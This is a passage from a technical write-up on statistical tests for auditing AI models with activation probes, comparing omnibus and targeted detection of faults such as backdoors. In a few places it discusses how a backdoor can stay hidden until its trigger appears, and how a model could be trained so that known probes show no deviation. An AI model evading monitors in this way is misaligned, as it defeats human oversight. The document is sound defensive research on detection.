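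Donoho and Jin's 2015 review applies a correction that Bradley Efron suggested for gene data. It subtracts the mean of all the z-scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation, so that the bulk of the panel defines what is normal. This is reasonable if few variables have shifted, but it would hide a dense deviation, because the shifted probes would change the mean and standard deviation.

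Even after this correction, the p-value depends on how the analyst obtains the benign distribution. In a dataset comparing two types of leukaemia across 3,571 genes, the higher criticism score was 6.1. Simulation with normal z-scores gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When Donoho and Jin shuffled each gene's measurements among the patients and recomputed the score 1,000 times, the p-value was about 0.01. Both p-values are significant at the 5% level, but an auditor who screens thousands of suspects at a strict level would reach different verdicts from them.

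Arias-Castro and Wang avoid estimating the shape of the distribution. Their test assumes only that benign deviations are symmetric around zero and that all real shifts are positive. The analyst ranks the deviations by absolute size, largest first, and adds up the signs of the first k, counting +1 for each positive and −1 for each negative. The test statistic is the largest value, over all k, of this sum divided by √k. If 11 of the 12 largest deviations are positive, the value at k = 12 is 10/√12 ≈ 2.9. If the suspect model is benign, the signs behave like coin flips whatever the spread of the deviations, so multiplying all the standard errors by the same factor doesn't change the statistic. The test reaches the detection boundary for normal data. It would fail on a panel where shifts go in both directions, and an error in the reference means could still cause false alarms.

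Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, replaces the known distribution with a control sample. With m control values and n suspect values, the statistic is

$$\max_t \sqrt{\frac{mn}{m+n}}\; \frac{F(t) - G(t)}{\sqrt{H(t)\,(1 - H(t))}}$$

where F(t), G(t) and H(t) are the shares of control, suspect and combined values at or below t. It depends only on ranks, so it works for any continuous benign distribution. Huang proves that it reaches the detection boundary for normal data if the control sample is at least as large as the suspect sample and the ratio of their sizes settles to a constant.

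Using the two-sample score across a probe panel would mean pooling scores from probes whose distributions may differ. It is better suited to a single probe and a batch of inputs, a few of which may contain a backdoor trigger. Suppose the auditor reads one probe on 1,000 benign inputs and 1,000 suspect inputs, and two benign scores and 12 suspect scores exceed some cut-off. The two-sample score at that cut-off is about 2.7. If the auditor knew that the benign rate was exactly 0.2%, the ordinary score would be about 7.1. Most of the difference comes from estimating the benign rate from only two examples above the cut-off, and a larger set of benign inputs would reduce it.

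## Correlated probes: distance, whitening and calibration

The cut-offs given so far for the sum test, the max test and higher criticism all assume independent probes. Probes on the same model are rarely independent, and even slight correlation can raise a nominal 5% false positive rate to 20%. An auditor can either build the correlations between probes on benign data into the statistic, which requires a lot of that data, or keep a simple statistic and set its cut-off from benign examples.

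### Why probes move together

The covariance matrix C of the activations records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Two linear probes with weights w₁ and w₂ have covariance w₁ᵀCw₂. Probes with similar weights will be correlated, but perpendicular ones can be too. For example, if a two-dimensional activation has uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 1, probes along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a correlation of 0.6.

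To test an input, the auditor needs the covariance of probe scores across benign inputs, but to test a model, the auditor needs the covariance of average probe scores across benign models. These can differ a lot. For example, a higher learning rate might shift the averages of hundreds of probes together, including probes whose scores are uncorrelated across prompts.

### What goes wrong under assumed independence

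Suppose every pair among 1,000 probes has a correlation of 0.1. For a benign suspect, the sum of squared deviations still averages 1,000, but its variance is twice the sum of all squared correlations (including each probe's correlation of 1 with itself). The correlations therefore raise the standard deviation from 44.7 to 148. With the usual cut-off of 1,074.7, the sum test flags about 20% of benign suspects.

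The max test controls false positives much better, because its Bonferroni cut-off is valid under any correlation. Its false positive rate here stays just under 5%. Strong correlation does reduce its power, though. If all 1,000 probes were copies of one another, a cut-off of 1.96 would be enough, but the Bonferroni cut-off would still be 4.06.

Higher criticism has the same problem as the sum test. On average, about 45.5 benign probes still lie more than two standard errors from the reference, but the standard deviation of that count rises from 6.6 to 16.6 because correlated probes tend to exceed that cut-off together. At this cut-off alone, about 9% of benign suspects would exceed the 5% threshold for HC⁺.

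### Mahalanobis distance and Hotelling's T²

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the deviation vector z among benign suspects. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2 = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$$

With one probe, this is z². With independent probes, it is the ordinary sum of squares. Now take two probes, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

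A suspect that deviates by (1, 1) has d² = 0.2/0.19 ≈ 1.05, while one that deviates by (1, −1) has d² = 3.8/0.19 = 20. The plain sum of squares is 2 for both. The difference between the two probe scores has a benign standard deviation of only √0.2 ≈ 0.45, so the second suspect's difference of 2 is about 4.5 standard deviations. If benign deviations are Gaussian, the p-values are 0.59 and 0.00005.

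Whitening z and then summing the squares of the whitened entries also gives d². Whitening multiplies z by a matrix U chosen so that UΣUᵀ is the identity matrix, which makes the benign entries uncorrelated with variance 1. Many matrices U satisfy this condition and all give the same d², but the result of a max test or higher criticism on the whitened entries depends on the choice of U.

Hotelling's T² is the version for averages, with a covariance matrix S estimated from data. For a batch of n inputs with average score vector x̄ and a known reference mean μ₀,

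$$T^2 = n(\bar{x} - \mu_0)^\top S^{-1} (\bar{x} - \mu_0)$$

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Cramér-Type Moderate Deviation for Hotelling's T² Statistics*, also write T² as the largest squared deviation, in standard-error units, of any weighted combination of the probes. To compare two batches, an auditor replaces μ₀ with the second batch's average and S/n with the sum of the two batches' covariances, each divided by its batch size.

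For a fixed number of probes and a large batch, T² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per probe. The approximation is less accurate in the far tail. Liu, Shao and colleagues prove that if the scores have finite third moments, the ratio of the true p-value to the chi-square p-value approaches 1 as long as T stays small compared with n^(1/6). For n = 10,000, n^(1/6) is only about 4.6.

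With few benign models, the chi-square cut-off is far too low. For ten probes it is 18.3 at the 5% level. If the auditor estimates the mean and covariance from 30 benign models and everything is Gaussian, the correct cut-off for a single suspect model is 34.0, and using 18.3 would flag 31% of benign suspects. With 12 benign models, the correct cut-off is about 1,070.

### Is the larger distance more suspicious?

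The (1, −1) deviation is rarer among benign models than (1, 1), but whether it is better evidence of a fault depends on how faults change the scores. If faulty models vary along the same directions as benign ones but more widely, d² ranks suspect models in the right order. If a fault raises both scores equally, their average is the best test and their difference gives no information about the fault.

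Directions with little benign variance are also the most sensitive to an incomplete reference. Suppose the suspect ran under slightly different conditions from the reference models, and this difference added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each probe. Allowing for the noise lowers the d² of (1, −1) from 20 to 10.5 and raises its p-value a hundredfold, to 0.005. The d² of (1, 1) barely changes. A flag that depends on a low-variance direction should therefore be checked for harmless causes.

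Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, found that large distances can have a harmless cause, such as a rare token. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the activations at each layer of three older language models and scored new tokens by their negative log-likelihood, which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. In the lower layers, the score largely tracked how rare a token was, though this effect faded in higher layers. Conversely, grammatical but implausible sentences, like "the customer served the waitress", did not stand out at any intermediate layer.

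### Fewer benign models than probes

Computing d² requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are fewer reference models than probes. The deviations of M models from their mean span at most M − 1 directions. With 20 models and 100 probes, there are at least 81 independent directions in which all 20 models have the same score, so the estimated variance there is zero. A new benign model will almost certainly differ from them in those directions, so its distance would be infinite. Zhang and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Rank-based Tests for High Dimensional Mean Problems*, give this as the reason Hotelling's test doesn't work in high dimensions.

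A pseudo-inverse avoids the division by zero by ignoring directions with no estimated variance. But it gives each of the M = 20 reference models the same squared distance from their mean, (M − 1)²/M = 18.05, whatever their scores were, so these distances can't serve as a benign distribution for ranking a suspect.

Singularity is harmless when it arises only because the panel has more linear probes than the layer has dimensions, since the auditor can drop the redundant probes without losing information.

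Reference data for single inputs is usually plentiful. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on a grammar benchmark stopped improving after about 1,000 reference sentences, or roughly 20 tokens for each of the 768 dimensions. At the same ratio, comparing models on 100 probes would take 2,000 benign models, which an auditor is unlikely to have. The covariance across prompts can be used to whiten differences between models only if retraining moves the scores in the same pattern as changing the prompt.

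### Substitutes for the full covariance

The simplest substitute is a diagonal matrix that keeps each probe's variance and sets every correlation to zero. Zhang and Feng trace tests that use a diagonal matrix to Srivastava and Du, and cite others that use the identity matrix. For scores already in standard-error units, both are equivalent to the sum test. The test remains valid when its statistic ignores the correlations, as long as the cut-off accounts for them. However, it treats the score pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) alike, so it can miss a suspect in which the scores of two normally matched probes differ.

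Shrinkage is a compromise between the estimated matrix S and its diagonal D:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1 - \lambda) S + \lambda D$$

The result is invertible for any λ above zero, as long as every probe varies. In directions where the benign models showed no variation, the assumed variance comes entirely from λD, so choosing λ is in effect guessing the variance in directions the auditor has no data on. A large λ makes the distance less sensitive to deviations that break a usual correlation, while a small λ lets estimation error dominate the distance.

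Projection onto the leading components keeps only the k directions in which benign models vary most and computes the distance within them. This makes sense if faults exaggerate normal variation. A fault that lies entirely in the discarded directions does not change this distance, so the auditor may want to test the squared length of the discarded part of the deviation separately.

A random projection also reduces the panel to k directions, but chooses them by chance. Because the choice doesn't depend on the data, T² on the projected scores keeps its usual Gaussian cut-off, provided k is smaller than M. This method requires no assumption about where a fault lies, but it weakens the signal from nearly every fault. With 100 independent probes and k = 10, the projection keeps an average of 10% of the total squared shift λ. The verdict may also change from one draw to the next, so the auditor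 has to fix the directions in advance or combine many draws into one statistic and calibrate that.

The table applies each method to the two-probe example, with p-values calculated from the true benign distribution:

| Method | p-value of (1, 1) | p-value of (1, −1) | Deviations it mutes or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance | 0.59 | 0.00005 | Along directions where benign models vary widely |
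| Diagonal | 0.32 | 0.32 | Those that break a usual correlation |
| Shrinkage, λ = 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.014 | The same, but less severely |
| First principal component | 0.30 | 1 | Anything outside the component |
| One random direction (median) | 0.32 | 0.32 | Those nearly perpendicular to the draw |

About 28% of random directions would flag the (1, −1) suspect at the 5% level.

### Higher criticism for correlated probes

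Ordinary higher criticism uses only the list of p-values, so it gives the same score whichever probes the small ones belong to. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, show that this wastes information. Their version first whitens z with a triangular matrix U. It then takes a copy of U, sets to zero all entries except those in a narrow band next to the diagonal, rescales each column to length 1, and multiplies the whitened vector by the copy's transpose. Roughly, each entry becomes the part of one probe's deviation that its neighbours in the list don't predict, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The final score is ordinary higher criticism on these entries, divided by a constant that depends on the width of the band.

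If the other probes predict 75% of a probe's benign variance, the remaining noise has half the probe's standard deviation, so a shift in that probe alone is twice as large relative to the noise. In general, this ratio grows by a factor of the square root of the probe's diagonal entry in Σ⁻¹. When that entry is the same for all probes, the detection boundary for r is divided by that entry. Hall and Jin conclude that independent noise is the hardest case.

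This conclusion relies on two assumptions that fit probe panels badly. The first is that correlations fall off with distance in the list, but a panel has no natural order. The second is that the shifted entries lie at random positions, which are nearly always far apart when few entries shift. However, a fault that moves the activation by a vector v moves each probe's output by w·v, where w is the probe's weight vector, so overlapping probes tend to shift together. In the two-probe example, correlation raises the squared distance of a one-unit shift in a single probe from 1 to 5.26. When both probes shift up by one unit, it lowers the squared distance from 2 to 1.05.

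The method also needs an accurate Σ. Hall and Jin mostly assume that Σ is known, and discuss estimating it from a long record of noise, such as a time series. For 1,000 values with β = 0.6, their condition requires a record much longer than about 1,000^1.4 ≈ 16,000 values. The same correlations repeat along a time series but not across a panel. They acknowledge that the difficulty of estimating Σ can prevent the method's use on genomic data, but add that correlation may be safe to ignore when it is weak and the tails are light.

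Geneticists face a similar problem because neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together. He and Wu (2011), in *Gene-based Higher Criticism methods for large-scale exonic single-nucleotide polymorphism data*, adapted higher criticism to use these correlations and report more power than with the smallest p-value or the ordinary version. The generalized higher criticism test, as *An Omnibus Test for Detecting Multiple Phenotype Associations* defines it, leaves the z-scores alone and corrects the standard deviation of the count. With S(t) the number of probes where |z| is at least t,

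$$GHC = \max_{t \ge t_0} \frac{S(t) - 2p\,(1 - \Phi(t))}{\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(S(t))}}$$

where the variance comes from the correlation matrix. In the panel with correlations of 0.1, a count of 66 at t = 2 scores 3.1 if the auditor assumes independence and 1.2 with the correct variance. *Powerful gene set analysis in GWAS with the Generalized Berk-Jones statistic* extends the Berk–Jones statistic to correlated markers using the same count.

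Generalized higher criticism never inverts Σ, so it works even when the estimate of Σ is singular, but noise in the estimated correlations still affects it. With 20 benign models, two independent probes have an estimated squared correlation of about 0.05 on average. Over 1,000 independent probes, these chance correlations would inflate the estimated standard deviation of the number of probes with |z| above t = 2 from 6.6 to about 36, which would hide almost any deviation.

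### Recomputing the statistic on benign models

For any of these statistics, the auditor can set a valid cut-off by ranking the suspect model's score among those of benign models that played no part in the fitting. A poor estimate of Σ then reduces power without causing false alarms.

The split matters more here than for a simple sum, as the 20 identical distances of 18.05 show. An auditor with 39 benign models could use 20 to estimate the covariance and choose λ or k, and keep 19 for ranking, the minimum for a test at the 5% level. A diagonal matrix has far fewer numbers to estimate, so it would leave more models for ranking and may well be the better choice with so few models.

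### What may be permuted

Permutation can replace held-out data when an auditor compares two groups, such as a suspect batch of inputs and a benign batch. If the groups don't differ, swapping their labels doesn't change the distribution of the test statistic, so the auditor reshuffles the labels many times, recomputes the statistic each time and counts how often it is at least as large as the original. Each input must keep its full vector of probe scores, because shuffling each probe separately destroys the correlations and brings back the false alarms caused by assuming independence. Donoho and Jin shuffled their leukaemia data separately for each gene, so even the more cautious of their two p-values, 0.01, doesn't account for correlation between genes.

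Related inputs restrict the shuffling further. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compares two models on tasks from 14 families whose members share a setup. Its test reverses the sign of the difference between the models for a whole family at a time, giving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sign assignments. In one comparison, 24 of them produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.0015. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses sets of six variants of one profile, each with a different group label, and permutes labels only within a set. It also warns against statistics that the permutation can't change, such as the gap between the highest and lowest score in a set, because their p-value is always 1.

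Permutation tests can also give false positives when data drift over time. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests for links between agents whose behaviour drifts as they learn. Permuting a whole series gave false positives 100% of the time. Permuting only within blocks of time lowered the rate to 78% with four blocks, 16.5% with eight and 5.5% with 16. Probe readings could also drift over a long text or over weeks of use.

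The choice of blocks can determine the result. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a game in which one language model can pay to learn of a hazard and warn another. One experiment compared signed warnings with anonymous ones, using 13 models, three replicates and six measures of behaviour, such as team success and unsafe choices. For each model and measure, Malenfant averaged the difference between signed and anonymous warnings over the replicates, then summed the squares of all 78 averages. This is a sum test on behaviour instead of activations.

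If signing makes no difference, reversing the sign of a difference vector does not change its distribution. Malenfant reversed the signs of all six measures together to preserve their correlations. The p-value was below 0.0001 when each of the 39 combinations of model and replicate got its own random sign, but 0.25 when all 13 models in a replicate shared a sign, which allows for anything those models had in common.

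The second result isn't evidence that signing has no effect. Three shared signs allow only eight assignments, and reversing all three leaves every square unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Six replicates would be needed for a p-value below 0.05, and 11 for one below 0.001. The p-value below 0.0001 is trustworthy only if the models' results within a replicate are independent, which the experiment doesn't establish. Malenfant also points out that the pairing doesn't show the order of the two conditions was random.

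A max test on the same data, with 39 separately assigned signs, gave p = 0.2487. This test also had no real chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. The largest difference, 22.2 percentage points, comes from one model's three replicates. Those three share a sign in a quarter of all assignments, which reproduces the difference exactly, so the p-value could not fall much below 0.25. The gap between the sum test and the max test therefore doesn't show that the deviation is dense.

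When an auditor tests a whole model, the block is the model, so swapping individual prompts between the suspect and a benign model is not a valid permutation. With one suspect and 19 benign models, the only valid permutations change which of the 20 is labeled the suspect, so the permutation test is the same as ranking the suspect among the 20 models.

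## Omnibus tests against targeted tests

The sum test, the max test, higher criticism and Hotelling's T² are all omnibus tests, designed to detect a deviation in any direction. An auditor who suspects a particular fault, such as a model having learned to recognise safety tests, can instead use a targeted test, which combines the probe scores in the way that best reveals that fault. This greatly increases power if the suspicion is right, but if it is wrong, the combined score may be no more informative than a random number.

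### The most powerful test for a known deviation

Suppose the auditor can write down the shifts that the fault would cause, δ = (δ₁, …, δ_p), in standard errors. The test then has to decide between only two hypotheses, that the scores have mean zero or that they have mean δ. The likelihood ratio is the probability density of the observed scores under the fault, divided by their density for a benign suspect. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), states that no test with the same false positive rate has more power than one that rejects when this ratio exceeds a cut-off k.

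The proof in the lecture slides *Mathematical Statistics II* compares the likelihood ratio test with any rival that has the same false positive rate. Because the rates are equal, the results that only the likelihood ratio test flags are exactly as probable for a benign suspect as the results that only the rival flags. Under the fault, the first set of results is at least k times as probable as it is for a benign suspect, and the second set is less than k times as probable. The likelihood ratio test therefore flags the fault at least as often as the rival.

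For independent probes, the likelihood ratio is

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_j \delta_j z_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \delta_j^2\Bigr)$$

The scores enter only through the weighted sum Σδ_j z_j, so the test rejects when that sum is large. Write Δ = √λ for the total shift, the length of δ. The standardised statistic is

$$T = \frac{1}{\Delta}\sum_j \delta_j z_j$$

T has a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is zero for a benign suspect and Δ for one with the fault. A one-sided test at the 5% level has power Φ(Δ − 1.645). Doubling every δ_j leaves T unchanged, so the auditor needs to know the direction of the deviation but not its size. If all the probes are linear and read the same layer in the same way, T is also a linear probe.

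With correlated probes, whose benign covariance matrix is Σ, the same derivation gives

$$T = \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}{\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}}$$

and the total shift becomes √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the Mahalanobis length of δ. The weights can look odd. Take two probes with a correlation of 0.9 and a fault that raises only the first, by 2. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.9. The second probe doesn't respond to the fault at all, but it predicts most of the first probe's benign variation, and subtracting it raises power from 64% to 99.8%. If the fault actually raises both probes by 2, those weights cancel nearly all of the deviation and power is only 12%, although the right weights would have given 66%.

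A targeted test also needs far fewer benign models than Hotelling's T². Once the auditor has fixed the weights, each benign model gives one value of the weighted sum, and the auditor can estimate the mean and spread of these values without knowing Σ. If the values are normally distributed, a test with 20 benign models has about 88% power to detect a total shift of 3, compared with 91% when the reference is known perfectly.

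### What a wrong guess costs

With 1,000 independent probes and a total shift of 3, a targeted test in the right direction has 91% power, while the sum test has about 8%. The max test has 19% power if the whole shift is in a single probe, and close to 5% if it is spread equally across all the probes.

If the guessed direction is wrong, T shifts by only cΔ, where c is the cosine of the angle between the guessed and true directions, and the power is Φ(cΔ − 1.645). At c = 0.3 and Δ = 3, the power is 23%. A direction chosen at random in 1,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 in size, so its power is close to 5%. If the guess points partly the wrong way, as at c = −0.3, the one-sided test flags the faulty suspect less often than it flags a benign one. A two-sided test avoids this but lowers the power for a correct guess from 91% to 85%.

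| Total shift | Targeted, right direction | Targeted, cosine 0.3 | Sum test | Cosine at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 23% | 8% | 0.07 |
| 5 | over 99% | 44% | 14% | 0.11 |
| 7 | over 99% | 68% | 29% | 0.16 |
| 10 | over 99% | 91% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 12 | over 99% | 97% | 92% | 0.25 |

With a total shift of 10, the sum test becomes the better choice when the cosine falls below about 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees. The guess can therefore be quite bad and still win. The comparison is less favourable to guessing when the deviation is sparse in the panel. If one probe shifts by 5, the max test has 84% power, and a guess needs a cosine of about 0.53 to match it. (With correlated probes, all these cosines apply to the whitened scores.)

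With 1,000 probes, the sum test needs a total shift of about 12 to reach the power that the right targeted test has at 3. The gap widens as the panel grows. *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) shows that for tests with the best worst-case power over d dimensions, the shift needed for a given power grows in proportion to d^(1/4). With 16,000 probes, the sum test needs a shift of about 23, while the targeted test still needs 3.

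### Every omnibus test contains a guess

The Neyman–Pearson lemma requires one exact alternative, but an auditor can construct one by assigning probabilities to many possible deviations and averaging their likelihoods accordingly. In *STATS 300C*, notes on a statistics course by Emmanuel Candès, Lin (2025) uses this method to find the limits of detection. Suppose exactly one probe shifts by μ, and every probe is equally likely to be the one that shifts. The likelihood ratio is then the average of exp(μz_j − μ²/2) over all the probes, where z_j is the score on probe j. The largest scores dominate this average, so the best test behaves much like a max test. If instead the shift is equally likely to be in any direction, the likelihood ratio depends only on the length of the score vector z, and the best test is the sum test.

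In Lin's example with a million variables, 2,400 of them shift by 1.1, and the sum test detects this about 66% of the time. The shift has length 1.1 × √2,400 ≈ 54, so a targeted test would do equally well if its direction had a cosine of 0.04 with the true shift. An auditor who knows even a little about the likely direction therefore loses a lot of power by treating all directions as equally likely.

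### Janssen's theorem

Could a cleverer omnibus test have good power everywhere? Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that none can when deviations are small. Take a set of perpendicular directions and any test with false positive rate α. For each direction, record the most by which the test's power differs from α for shifts of up to K standard errors. The squares of these differences add up to at most

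$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(e^{K^2} - 1\bigr)$$

At α = 5% and K = 2, the squared differences between power and α can sum to at most 2.55 across perpendicular directions. A direction with 50% power contributes 0.45² = 0.2025 to this sum, so at most 12 directions can have 50% power. A test with equal power in 1,000 perpendicular directions can have at most about 10% power in each.

The limit holds because a test's verdict can't correlate strongly with many independent variables at once. Each direction has a score, which is the likelihood ratio of a shift of size K, minus 1. If the suspect is benign, each score has mean zero and variance e^(K²) − 1, and the scores for perpendicular directions are independent. A test's extra power in a direction equals the covariance between that direction's score and the verdict (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass). The verdict has variance α(1 − α), and its squared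 correlations with the independent scores add up to at most 1. Multiplying this bound by the variances of the verdict and a score gives Janssen's limit.

For shifts up to a fixed size, power therefore stays within any chosen margin of α outside a limited number of dimensions. This limit doesn't depend on the test, or on the sample size if the auditor measures shifts in standard errors. (Janssen's printed bound on the number of dimensions divides by the margin, but the proof uses squared excess power, so the divisor should probably be the margin squared.)

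The theorem barely restricts tests for large deviations. At K = 3 the limit is 385, enough in principle for 1,900 directions with 50% power, so it doesn't constrain a panel of 1,000 probes. A sum test on such a panel will usually detect a total shift of 12 in any direction. For small shifts, though, *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses* (Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, 2006) cites Janssen in calling reasonable power over more than a few perpendicular directions hopeless. It concludes that prior information matters even more in testing than in estimation.

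Many familiar omnibus tests detect some kinds of deviation better than others, and their users did not choose which. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has some power against every deviation from a uniform distribution, but Bickel and colleagues note that it mainly detects a change in the share of values below one half. Higher criticism and its relatives do best against deviations in the tails, but they may have no asymptotic power against a large class of deviations in the middle of the distribution, according to *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences*. In the setting of *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024), Pearson's chi-square for grouped counts has no asymptotic power against small deviations whose positive and negative parts cancel.

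The shifts an omnibus test detects best depend partly on which probes are in the panel. Suppose 50 of 100 probes are near-copies of a sentiment probe, and the other 50 are independent of it and of one another. A shift of 3 along the sentiment direction adds 9 to the sum of squares for each of the 50 copies, and a correctly calibrated sum test detects it about 85% of the time. The same shift in any other probe adds 9 only once, and power is about 6%. If the auditor keeps only one sentiment probe, power is about 22% for a shift of this size in any of the 51 directions. An auditor who assembles a panel from whatever probes are available therefore favors some shifts over others, perhaps without noticing.

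### The argument for an omnibus test

The usual argument for an omnibus test is that nobody knows what the fault looks like. According to this argument, a test for any deviation will find the fault if it leaves a trace in the activations, the trace is larger than ordinary variation between benign models, and the panel covers it. Each of these premises is open to question.

Auditors usually know more about what to look for than the argument assumes. They can often list behaviours they fear, such as deception or sabotage, and build probes for them from examples. The table shows that a guess only has to be partly right for a targeted test to be useful. The assumption of ignorance is more plausible for faults that nobody has thought of, and for those there is no good alternative to the omnibus test.

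Whether a fault leaves a trace in the activations depends on the prompts. A backdoor may have no detectable effect until its trigger appears. If so, the averages over ordinary prompts stay normal, and no combination of probes helps. An auditor who tests the input on which the model misbehaves can more safely assume that the fault leaves a trace.

A trace can also be too small to detect against τ, the variation between benign models. If τ = 0.10 on each of 1,000 independent probes, the sum test has only an 8% chance of detecting a fault that moves every probe by 0.01, even with unlimited prompts.

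Auditors have more control over coverage than over the other premises. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and equal noise in each, 100 perpendicular probes capture on average 2.4% of the squared length of a deviation in a random direction. A total shift of 20 in the full activation therefore becomes a shift of about 3 in the panel. More probes would capture more of the deviation but also add noise to the omnibus test.

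### The argument for a targeted test

A targeted test needs just two premises: the auditor can name the fault in advance, and the probe measures that fault in this model.

Any list of faults for targeted testing will be incomplete, but adding faults to it reduces power only gradually. At a total shift of 3, a targeted test with a Bonferroni correction detects its own fault 58% of the time for a list of 20 faults, 39% for 100 and 19% for 1,000. If the list includes every probe in the panel, the procedure is a one-sided max test, so targeted and omnibus testing are two ends of a scale. Someone who knows the list may also be able to evade the test by training a model so that the listed probes show no deviation.

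The premise that the probe measures the fault is harder to defend. A probe finds whatever separates its training examples, which may be the topic rather than the harm. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used broad sets of harmful and harmless requests to fit probes on five models, then tested them on pairs of requests that shared a topic but differed in whether the requested action was harmful. In the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

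Such a probe has a large cosine with "dangerous topic" and a smaller one with "harmful request". The activations may still contain the distinction, and Schwarz recovered it in the three models tested by training directly on matched pairs. But to do this, an auditor needs good examples of the fault, not just a name for it.

### Different and harmful

An omnibus test can show that the suspect model differs from the benign reference, but even a very small p-value doesn't show whether the difference is harmful. To judge harm, an auditor would have to compare how probable the scores are for a harmful model with how probable they are for an unusual but harmless one.

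Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are harmful, 90 are harmless but were trained with a method missing from the reference, and 900 are ordinary. The test flags 90% of the first two groups and 5% of the ordinary models, which gives 9 harmful models, 81 harmless but unusual ones and 45 ordinary ones. Only 9 of the 135 flagged models, or 7%, are harmful, although the test worked as designed. Adding models trained with the missing method to the reference would raise this to about 15%.

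A similar confusion between hypotheses appears in audits of language models for bias. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) ask whether models treat a combination of two identities differently than the identities' separate effects predict. Many audits flag a combination if it lies further from the average than either identity alone, and test this by shuffling identity labels. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, so the null hypothesis is that identity doesn't matter at all. On synthetic data in which the two identities' effects were purely additive, this procedure flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations, all of them false positives.

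Rahul and colleagues instead fit a model in which the identities' effects add, and test only what it leaves unexplained. This method flagged 0.09 false combinations per dataset on continuous answers. It also recovered 84% of the interactions they planted, against 32% for the old criterion with a corrected null distribution. An auditor of activations could also estimate the effects of known harmless differences, such as learning rate or prompt length, and test the remainder. But Rahul and colleagues say their measure captures interaction, not harm, and they treat the flagged combinations as candidates for closer scrutiny.

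### Weights and restricted directions

Many tests are possible between targeting one named direction and covering all directions. Bickel and colleagues propose tests with as much power as possible in a few directions of interest and some power against large deviations elsewhere. They weight each direction by its importance, use either a weighted sum of squares or the largest weighted deviation as the test statistic, and set the cut-off with the bootstrap.

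For example, a sum test on 1,000 independent probes might give tenfold weight to the squared deviations of the ten probes that matter most. If all ten shift by 1.73, the weighted test has about 94% power, compared with 17% for the ordinary sum test. If ten other probes shift by that amount instead, weighting reduces power from 17% to 11%. The possible gain is much larger than the loss here because the ordinary sum test has little power to begin with.

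Weighted Bonferroni applies the same idea to the max test. The auditor gives each probe a share of the 5% false positive rate, and because the shares add up to 5%, the overall rate is at most 5% under any correlation. Giving half of the 5% to ten priority probes lowers their cut-off from 4.06 to 3.02 and raises the cut-off for the other 990 to 4.21. A priority probe that shifts by 4 then crosses its cut-off 84% of the time, up from 48%, while any other probe with the same shift does so 42% of the time. The auditor must choose the shares before looking at the suspect's scores, since the 5% limit would no longer be guaranteed if the shares were chosen to favour the largest deviations.

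Sometimes the auditor knows only the signs of the shifts. If a higher score on every probe means worse behaviour, only upward shifts matter, and the possible deviations form a cone instead of the whole space. *Inference Under Convex Cone Alternatives for Correlated Data* shows that a test restricted to a cone has more power against small deviations inside it than an unrestricted test. For independent probes and upward shifts, the restricted statistic adds up the squares of the positive deviations and ignores the negative ones. When all 1,000 probes rise by 0.3, the restriction raises the power from 62% to over 99%. The restricted test would miss a fault that lowers the scores.

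### Splitting the false positive rate

An auditor can also run a few targeted tests and one omnibus test, splitting the 5% significance level between them. With 2.5% for one targeted test and 2.5% for the sum test, power against the named fault at a total shift of 3 falls from 91% to 85%. For an unforeseen fault with a total shift of 10, the sum test's power falls from 69% to 58%. If five targeted tests share the first 2.5%, each has 66% power at a shift of 3. Unless the auditor is very confident about which faults are possible, avoiding the choice between the two kinds of test seems worth losing a few percentage points of power on each.

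*Exact conditional goodness-of-fit tests for the mixed membership stochastic block model* (Majumdar, 2025) similarly uses six named discrepancies, with no catch-all measure, to check whether a statistical model of a network leaves anything unexplained. The discrepancies include how often links are mutual and how often they close triangles. Each one gets a rank p-value from simulated networks, and a Bonferroni correction combines the six into one verdict. Because the discrepancies are named, a rejection also identifies what the model fails to explain. Majumdar avoids some general-purpose measures of misfit because they take the same value for every simulated network and so can never reject.

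The split doesn't have to be equal. *Power Enhancement in High Dimensional Cross-Sectional Tests* (2013) adds a second term to an omnibus statistic. The term is zero unless some entry exceeds a cut-off that benign entries almost never reach, so in the limit it adds no false positives. In a panel of 1,000 probes, a cut-off of 4.89 adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate. If one probe shifts by 5, adding the term raises the power of the sum test from 14% to about 59%.

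### Naming the probes

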